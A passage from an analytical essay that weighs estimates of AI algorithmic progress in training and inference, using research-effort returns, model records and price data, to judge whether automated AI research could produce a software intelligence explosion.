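Tadepalli then draws 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns (r_E) and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns (r_C). Efficiency returns are above 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. Both are above 1 in 49% of draws, and in those draws the model produces a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

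The claim that inference efficiency is the binding constraint is based on efficiency having the lower return in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and occurs 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

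The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates, and dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives very different results.

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Log points a year | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to pretrain language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
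| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the price estimate concerns inference, so it gets half the weight. It gets no more than that because it covers only a few open models over a short period. With equal weights, r_E would be 0.92, below the threshold. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise r_E to 1.26.

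The average uses the three training estimates as if halving the compute needed to train a model also halved the compute needed to run it. Under the even split between parameters and tokens that Eth and Davidson use, the compute needed to run a model falls only by the square root of the factor by which training compute falls. Applying that rule to the three estimates would lower r_E to about 0.87.

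The measure of research effort in the denominator matters even more. If it includes experiment compute, research effort grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and r_E falls to 0.80. Tadepalli uses this growth rate only as the upper end of the range for research effort. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would put r_E at about 4.4, far outside the simulated range. The broader count has some justification, because the price estimate comes from models that many companies released, while the baseline counts staff at a few leading laboratories.

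Tadepalli suggests that a regulator could rule out an explosion by limiting efficiency progress, and calculates that lowering r_E by about 6% from the baseline would be enough. Changing the weights alone moves r_E by more than that, so the 6% figure is too precise to plan around.

### What the model counts as efficiency, and what it leaves out

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" more broadly than the usual sense of inference efficiency, which holds performance fixed. If an AI system starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli's model counts this as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call the system more capable. The system could already write code, and it now produces more value per unit of compute. In the model, capability grows only when AI becomes able to do a task that people previously had to do.

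Post-training can therefore improve both capability and efficiency. Reinforcement learning that lets a model finish a two-day project for the first time raises capability. If the same training also makes the model's shorter programs more reliable, that improvement counts as an efficiency gain. A method that has the model reason for longer may raise capability but lower efficiency, because each task then takes more compute.

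This makes the claim about the binding constraint weaker than it sounds. The model requires output per unit of compute to grow fast, which could happen because AI systems do better work as well as because they become cheaper to run. Prices at a fixed test score reflect improvements in the quality of work only to the extent that developers use them to make cheaper systems that perform at the old level.

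The model also doesn't measure the returns to working on efficiency rather than capability. A single technology level drives both, and both returns have the same total research effort in the denominator. In practice, a laboratory could move researchers to whichever kind of progress was holding it back. If r_C is three times r_E, moving some researchers from capability to efficiency might keep both above 1, in which case the model would understate the chance of an explosion. How much this would help depends on how much extra efficiency those researchers would produce, which can't be estimated from the calibration.

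Tadepalli acknowledges several other limits. The model includes compute only as a way to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't slow progress in it. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as just more efficient at that task, although some forecasts expect this ability to drive an explosion. People always keep some tasks in the model, which makes it unsuitable for studying full automation. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures mostly beginning in late 2022 and the price data running from April 2024 to November 2025.

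The model also assumes that AI researchers duplicate each other's work about as much as human researchers do, because its estimate of returns comes from a period when people did most of the research. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If so, lower running costs would produce less progress than r_E implies. Naam concedes that there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

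Progress also feeds back into research without delay in the model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, growth can become infinite in finite time only if the "generation time", the time needed to complete the feedback loop once, quickly shrinks towards zero. The generation time probably differs between the two kinds of progress. A laboratory can apply a faster way of running models to its existing model, but it may need months to train a new model with a better method.

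### Separate feedback loops for training and inference

Cunningham and colleagues also separate training efficiency from inference efficiency, but in their model the two kinds of progress add up. They treat AI research as a network in which each link has a strength, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the strengths around a loop gives the strength of the loop. After an adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, progress in capabilities accelerates on its own if

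core loop + inference loop > 1

In the core loop, better training methods produce a more capable model, which finds still better training methods. In the longer inference loop, the more capable model finds ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips supply more AI labour, which improves training methods.

With made-up strengths of 0.8 for the core loop and 0.3 for the inference loop, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although progress from the core loop alone would fade. With a core loop of 1.1, progress would accelerate even if inference efficiency never improved. This seems to contradict Tadepalli, partly because the definitions differ. In the core loop, a more capable model can do better research with the same compute, and Tadepalli counts much of that improvement as efficiency.

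Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite a METR test in which AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars. If additional AI labour adds nothing to training research, the inference loop has a strength of zero, however cheap the labour becomes. A single optimisation task is limited evidence about research as a whole, but the result casts doubt on the idea that inference efficiency now limits progress.

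They also consider what happens when AI speeds up only some parts of the research. They expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, than with designing new model architectures. This uneven speedup could produce a brief growth spurt. Suppose a process has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no compute, the whole process is only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the step that AI can't improve.

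### A rough calibration of the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. With their value of 1 for returns to research, progress sustains itself if gaining those 4.5 points also doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for progress to sustain itself, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

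The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also needs compute, so faster engineering raises total research effort by less than the survey figure.

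However, the 15% threshold depends on the returns to research. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. An average since early 2025 may also understate the recent effect, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The note calls the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, as quoted by the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Outsiders can't check that figure because the data are private.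 Even if it is right, the acceleration might not continue without more chips, since AI can speed up research a great deal while the loop stays below the threshold.

### The data that laboratories could release

Besides the breakdowns of staff and compute, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for the training compute of models released since 2024, to better estimate how fast training efficiency is growing. They want efficiency measured at several scales of training, because an improvement that works only in large runs may not help a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. They also want companies to publish total research spending each year, with a price index to separate growth in effort from changes in wages and chip prices.

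Those figures would improve estimates for the core loop, but Tadepalli is most uncertain about how quickly the compute needed to run leading models falls at a fixed level of performance. Public prices are a poor proxy for this rate, but a company could measure it directly by recording how much compute successive models need to complete the same set of research tasks equally well.

Even a precise rate of progress would have to be compared with the research effort that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would show how much each contributes but would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with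 both.

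## What records of past models show about pretraining

AI companies publish few of those figures, so researchers estimate the pace of progress in training from each model's training compute, performance and release date. By their estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year by a factor of anywhere from under 3 to about 60. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things and partly because they are based on too few models.

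### Two ways to read the record

The simpler design fixes a score and tracks the training compute needed to reach it over time. The researcher lists the models that reach the score, keeps each one that used less compute than all earlier ones, and fits a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. OpenAI's study of image recognition, the source of the 16-month doubling time, used this design. It found that later methods could match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, with 44 times less compute.

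According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of benchmark and score threshold can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress by around a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which leaves little for better methods to explain. They might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so better methods then seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

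A trend fitted to very few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this rate, extended over a year, would increase compute efficiency by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

The other design fits one equation to all the models, relating performance to compute and release date. Any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain is attributed to better software. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the equation. The effects of compute and software are also hard to separate, because newer models usually have both more compute and better software.

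### From 2.7-fold to 6-fold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such an equation to models from 2012 to 2023. They collected more than 400, of which 231 had the necessary data, and left out about 50 of those so that no single paper supplied more than three. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. In simplified notation, their equation is:

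loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Loss is the prediction error, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. A and B are constants, and α and β here measure how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. Each year has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^a and the data by e^b. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year from better software alone.

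"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014, but no comparison of models in the dataset shows a gain that large. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, accounts for about a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average pace.

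Training efficiency in image recognition improved at almost the same rate, doubling about every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for that doubling time.

Text prediction is a narrow measure of what a model can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. Their method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model, so it can compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

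C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

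Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated rate of progress. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of about 4-fold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models together raises it to 0.22 and lowers the rate to 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which models count as the frontier. These lower rates probably understate progress, because newer models also have better software and the fitted k includes some of its effect.

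Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance with METR's time horizons instead. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. Across the industry, horizons have grown faster than this relationship would predict from the growth in training compute. The unexplained growth implies software progress of 3.5-fold a year (95% interval about 1.9 to 37). The relationship between compute and horizon is based on only two families, and the Qwen horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

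### Catching up with existing models

The highest estimates concern how quickly developers reproduce a capability that already exists. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how much better the best models would get from software alone. Catch-up is probably faster because later developers can use distillation and already know that the capability is possible.

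Scher applied the fixed-score design to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for every five points on the index. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how reliable he judged each line to be falls almost 60-fold. The individual lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The steepest has six models, released within seven months of each other. Overall, he expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

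Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the LLaMA-based estimate, argued that such a wide range makes the method unreliable. He first attributed the high average to a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3. He withdrew that explanation after Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

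His other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Even so, Shah agreed that catch-up progress is faster than 3-fold a year.

Catch-up rates are a poor guide to whether AI research can sustain itself at the frontier, because developers there have no stronger model to learn from. They are more relevant to how cheaply a company could reproduce the AI researchers it already has, but only if the model that is cheaper to train also costs less to run.

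### Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year

Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed these estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He gives weight to the agreement among different methods, which all point to gains of several-fold a year. He also cites OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge. Comparisons of this kind suggest 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

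The agreement between methods is weaker evidence because all the recent estimates use Epoch AI's data on models, and two of them rely partly on Llama 3.1 to measure how much extra compute improves models. Ho also has doubts about the estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gap.

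### What the records cannot separate

The 2024 study measured only text prediction, so it largely excludes post-training. The later studies use benchmark scores that reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly represent pretraining because companies publish little about how much compute post-training takes. A company that spends more compute on reinforcement learning may therefore appear to have found a more efficient way to pretrain, so the increase from 2.7-fold to 6-fold or more does not show that pretraining research has sped up.

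The records also don't show whether a model needed fewer tokens because the tokens were better or because the training method made better use of them. They provide limited evidence on whether progress saved tokens or parameters, which determines whether better training also makes models cheaper to run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared a 2012 network with GPT-3 and attributed 81% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, 17% to more efficient use of data, and only 2% to more efficient use of parameters.

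If that split is right, the even split that Eth and Davidson assume assigns too much of the gain to parameters, and past progress in pretraining did little to increase the number of models that a stock of chips can run. But Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters.

New inventions are also hard to distinguish from the effects of larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that at small scales the gain over a decade could be only about 20-fold, far below the 22,000-fold extrapolation. This makes even the definition of progress ambiguous. Two measures described in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) may give different answers: how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, and how much less 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model.

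### If better laboratories use less data

Another problem with the equation in the 2024 study is that it assumes all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result.

Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods can release a leading model without an enormous dataset, while a competitor with weaker methods needs more data to reach about the same performance. Someone comparing the two models would conclude that extra data hardly helps. Datasets have grown over the years as models have improved, so an equation that underestimates the effect of data attributes too much of the improvement to better software.

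Whitfill has some evidence that this happened. In experiments that keep the training method fixed, the exponent on data (β in the equation above) is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of software progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so he suggests that the study may have overstated the rate about ninefold. Compute requirements would then fall about 1.12-fold a year, halving about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

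He calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year produces estimates from 16.5% to 93% when the correlation between data and software quality is moderately positive or negative.

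Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely. The later studies partly support him, because they measure the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. Differences between laboratories can't distort that measurement, although they may still affect which models reach the frontier. Progress of 1.12-fold a year is within the range across the three LLaMA families but below the interval from the time-horizon study, which Whitfill co-wrote.

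### From rates to returns

In 2025 Ho and Whitfill combined rates of progress with counts of research papers to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Their central estimates were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish.

Language models and image recognition improved at nearly the same speed, so most of the difference between 1.89 and 1.26 must come from how fast the number of papers grew. That difference is weak evidence that research on language models pays off best, because paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For example, many language models use residual connections, a way of passing information around the layers of a network. That idea owes much to research on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out.

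Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort on language models by the growth of OpenAI's staff and research compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and compute by 1.3. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, total effort grew by about 1.15. They estimated software progress at 1.1 log points (3-fold) a year, which gives an r of about 0.95. Changing the measure of effort halved the estimate of r for language models, a bigger difference than the one between the estimates for language models and image recognition.

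The chess figure is the most reliable of these because Erdil and colleagues had their best data on chess. They found that dividing one growth rate by another, as in the OpenAI calculation, probably overstates the returns for chess substantially. The chess figure falls just inside their 90% interval for image recognition, so these records give little reason to think that returns differ between kinds of software.

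The choice of progress estimate matters even more than the choice of effort measure. The table divides each progress estimate by the same growth in OpenAI's effort.

| Estimate of software progress | Yearly fall in compute needed | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 1.12-fold | 0.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 0.9 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
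| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |

Ho's 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.4. The comparison is rough because the 2.7-fold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the effort figures start in 2022. OpenAI's staff and compute were also used for every kind of research, so none of these values measures the return to pretraining alone.

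All of these estimates also assume that experiment compute keeps growing. If the stock of chips is fixed, r is multiplied by the weight on labour, as in Forethought's model. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at one-third, which divides every value of r by three. Even Ho's best guess of 10-fold progress a year then gives an r of about 0.7, and progress would have to be about 32-fold a year for r to reach 1.

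## What price records show about inference

AI companies publish even less about the compute they use to run models than about training, so researchers study prices instead. The companies sell access to their models at a posted price per million tokens, usually charging more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). If competition keeps prices close to costs, halving the compute a model needs should roughly halve its price.

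By one well-known estimate, the price of a given level of performance has fallen 50-fold a year. When researchers try to remove the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, the decline is about 3-fold a year. That is no faster than most estimates for pretraining, and some of it comes from better training.

### What else moves prices

Cheaper chips and lower profit margins reduce prices without any improvement in software. Costs also depend on batch size, the number of requests a chip handles at once. To write a token, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the cost of an output token varies 10-fold to 48-fold with how full the batch is. A provider that attracts more customers can therefore cut its cost per token substantially with the same chips and software. A laboratory with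 thousands of automated researchers could probably fill its batches from the start, so a price fall that comes from fuller batches is little help in estimating how many more researchers it could run.

### Epoch AI's range of 9-fold to 900-fold

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, just as the training studies tracked the least training compute needed to reach one. They used several scores on each of six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots.

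The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted trend is a 40-fold fall per year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the trends range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raises the median to 200-fold.

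The steepest trends are based on few data points. The study accepted any trend with at least four, and the one for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond has exactly four, all within eight months. The price fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in that time, but a trend that short could easily reflect a price war or one unusually cheap model. Cottier and colleagues didn't try to separate the causes. They suggested that lower margins might explain some of the fall, but found no clear evidence of it.

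As Shah did for the catch-up estimates, they warned that tuning models to benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) repeats this warning and calls the earlier study less than ideal evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The newer article estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which still includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

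### From the raw price to the software gain

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of the fall in inference prices that comes from software. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so none should be able to charge much more than it costs to run.

They also changed what they priced. They multiplied the tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to late 2025. A model that charges little per token but writes ten times as many tokens gets no undeserved credit. They then fitted this equation:

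log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point difference matters more. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

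The table shows the calculation for GPQA Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, divided by 1.43 for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond result is 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold. This is the estimate behind the price figure in Tadepalli's calibration.

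On a log scale, software accounts for about 70% of the total price fall on GPQA Diamond and hardware for 21%. The remaining 9% is the gap between open-weight models and all models. On AIME, that gap is 37% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to competition, since closed models had higher margins that competition could reduce. Some of the gap could also be real progress that closed developers kept to themselves, in which case the 3-fold figure is too low for the leading laboratories.

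The hardware adjustment is also slightly uncertain. The factor of 1.43 comes from assuming that the cost of a fixed level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year (1 / 0.7). But the cited Epoch AI source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of only 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would give a software gain of about 3.5-fold, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

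The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the GPQA Diamond price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The software factor was 0.85 (interval 0.43 to 1.70), a slight loss of efficiency. AIME still showed a 1.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues defend keeping only models that beat their predecessors. They argue that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that cost-conscious users choose the cheapest model that is good enough. This is reasonable, and a laboratory would choose a model for its automated researchers the same way. However, later models have more predecessors to beat, so this filter pushes the estimate towards a faster fall in price.

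In a study of energy use cited as support, models became 3.1 times more efficient between 2023 and 2025 on the same hardware. If that is the total gain over two years, efficiency rose only about 1.8-fold a year.

Progress also differs by capability. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Automated research would need models near the top, where prices fell fastest. But the price record there is short, and distillation from stronger models probably contributes a lot to the decline.

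### Input tokens, output tokens and smaller models

An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, posted on the forum LessWrong, used mid-2025 prices for both old and new open-weight models, so all the models were running on current hardware and the comparison needed no separate hardware adjustment. The estimated efficiency gain was about 12-fold a year when the analysis followed the cheapest models within bands of scores on a general knowledge test, but 3-fold to 4-fold a year when it used a regression on all models with middling scores.

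The 4-fold figure is for a blended price of three input tokens to one output token, and the 3-fold figure is for output tokens alone. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it must generate its answer one token at a time.

Output prices matter more for automated research because a model that reasons at length, writes code and drafts reports produces a lot of text. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data also depend mostly on output. The fall in the blended price therefore probably overstates how much cheaper this work has become. Input still matters for AI agents, which reread their files and earlier steps as they work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Gundlach and colleagues found that stored input tokens were a significant part of the cost.

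The earlier analysis also split the price of running a model into the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and the cost per active parameter. Developers have reduced the number of active parameters by training smaller models to the same quality and by designing models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The cost per active parameter falls when engineers find faster ways to serve a given model. Among the better models, this cost showed only a relatively small trend. This suggests that smaller models explain much of the fall in price at that level, although the analysis gives no exact split. A price series for inference therefore partly measures the results of training research.

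### Price per token and price per task

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, covers a later period, from January 2025 to July 2026, and finds a much slower fall. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how the price per token changed each month for models of equal capability. The price fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. All of the fall occurred in 2025. The estimated price rose slightly from January to July 2026, but the rise could be due to chance.

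Zhu's results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because his index covers every benchmarked model on sale, while they followed the cheapest ones. But the lowest prices in his data also fell slowly, by 1.6-fold a year among models above the starting median of capability and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. These figures include the effect of cheaper hardware. If hardware costs kept falling 1.43-fold a year, Zhu's main estimate implies a software gain of only about 1.2-fold a year. Software progress may have slowed, or sellers may have kept more of their savings as profit.

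Some evidence points to the second explanation. Zhu found that the posted price of an existing model fell by only about 7% a year. Better chips and serving software should have lowered the cost of running those models by more than that, so list prices seem to follow costs poorly once a model is on sale. Half of the fall in his index came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds moderate rates when grouping models by market tier. Prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6-fold).

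The capability scale is another weakness. Zhu flagged six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data and recalculated the index without them. The ranking of models barely changed, but in one version of the index the yearly fall in price shrank from 0.89 log points to 0.38. Every study that tracks price at "fixed capability" has this problem, because the result depends on how far apart models are on the scale, and correct rankings don't guarantee correct distances.

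These token prices don't measure the cost of a completed task. Suppose a new model's tokens cost a third as much to produce, but it uses four times as many to finish a task. The task then costs a third more, and the same chips complete a quarter less work. A laboratory's token costs could fall every year while it runs fewer AI researchers on the same chips.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The estimated price rose or fell depending on the method and the months covered.

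| Series | Change in log price per task, per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One regression on all months, from April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month rolling window, from September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month rolling window, from March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, so his series can't show whether a model's own use of tokens changed over time. The series also leave out most of the models that were cheapest for a given task.

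A 2026 Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman does follow those models. According to Zhu, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given level has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's series can't be used to test this estimate, because the estimate covers total cost, including hardware and margins, and starts earlier.

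Token prices can also understate progress. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year, even though the price per token was nearly three times as high.

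These gains apply only at a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Better models are often larger and reason for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs per task mostly reflect longer tasks. It estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share hasn't increased. Longer tasks can't explain the rise on benchmarks with fixed questions. But the comparison with human costs suggests that automated research could remain affordable, even if the same chips can run fewer automated researchers.

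### Whether inference has improved faster than pretraining

The price records don't show that inference has improved faster than training. The most careful estimate of the software gain in inference, 3.2-fold a year, falls between two estimates for training, 2.7-fold from Ho and colleagues and 3.5-fold from Whitfill and colleagues. It is below the later 6-fold estimate for training and Ho's own best guess of 10-fold. The intervals are all wide and overlap. Comparing the raw 50-fold fall in prices with 3-fold progress in training mostly sets a market price against a technical measure.

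The two rates aren't independent either. If training gains are split evenly between parameters and tokens, as Eth and Davidson assume, a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency makes models about 1.6 times cheaper to run. That would leave only about a 2-fold gain from everything specific to inference. A 6-fold training gain would leave 1.3-fold, and a 10-fold gain almost nothing. If training research mainly saves tokens instead, nearly all of the 3.2-fold fall must come from other sources.

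Overtraining explains part of the fall in inference prices. A developer can train a small model on far more data than would be optimal for its training budget, so that it matches a larger model but costs less to run. This lowers the price of inference by using more compute in training. Correcting only for the price of chips doesn't remove this effect. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep lowering prices this way only by diverting more of them from other uses.

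To turn the 3.2-fold gain into returns to research effort, we would need to know how fast the effort behind it grew between early 2024 and late 2025. That effort includes staff time and experiment compute at model developers, at the companies that host open-weight models, and among the outside researchers who write serving software. No one has published its growth rate. If effort also grew 3.2-fold a year, r would be 1. If it doubled each year, r would be 1.7, with a range of 0.6 to 2.8 from the uncertainty in the price estimate alone. If it quadrupled, r would be 0.8, with a range of 0.3 to 1.4.

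The effort counted must also be the effort that produced the gain. Counting only the engineers who make models run faster, while crediting them with smaller models that came out of training research, would overstate the returns to their work. If their own work produced a 2-fold gain each year and their number also doubled each year, r would be 1 instead of 1.7.

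## Experiments that retrain old designs with and without each improvement

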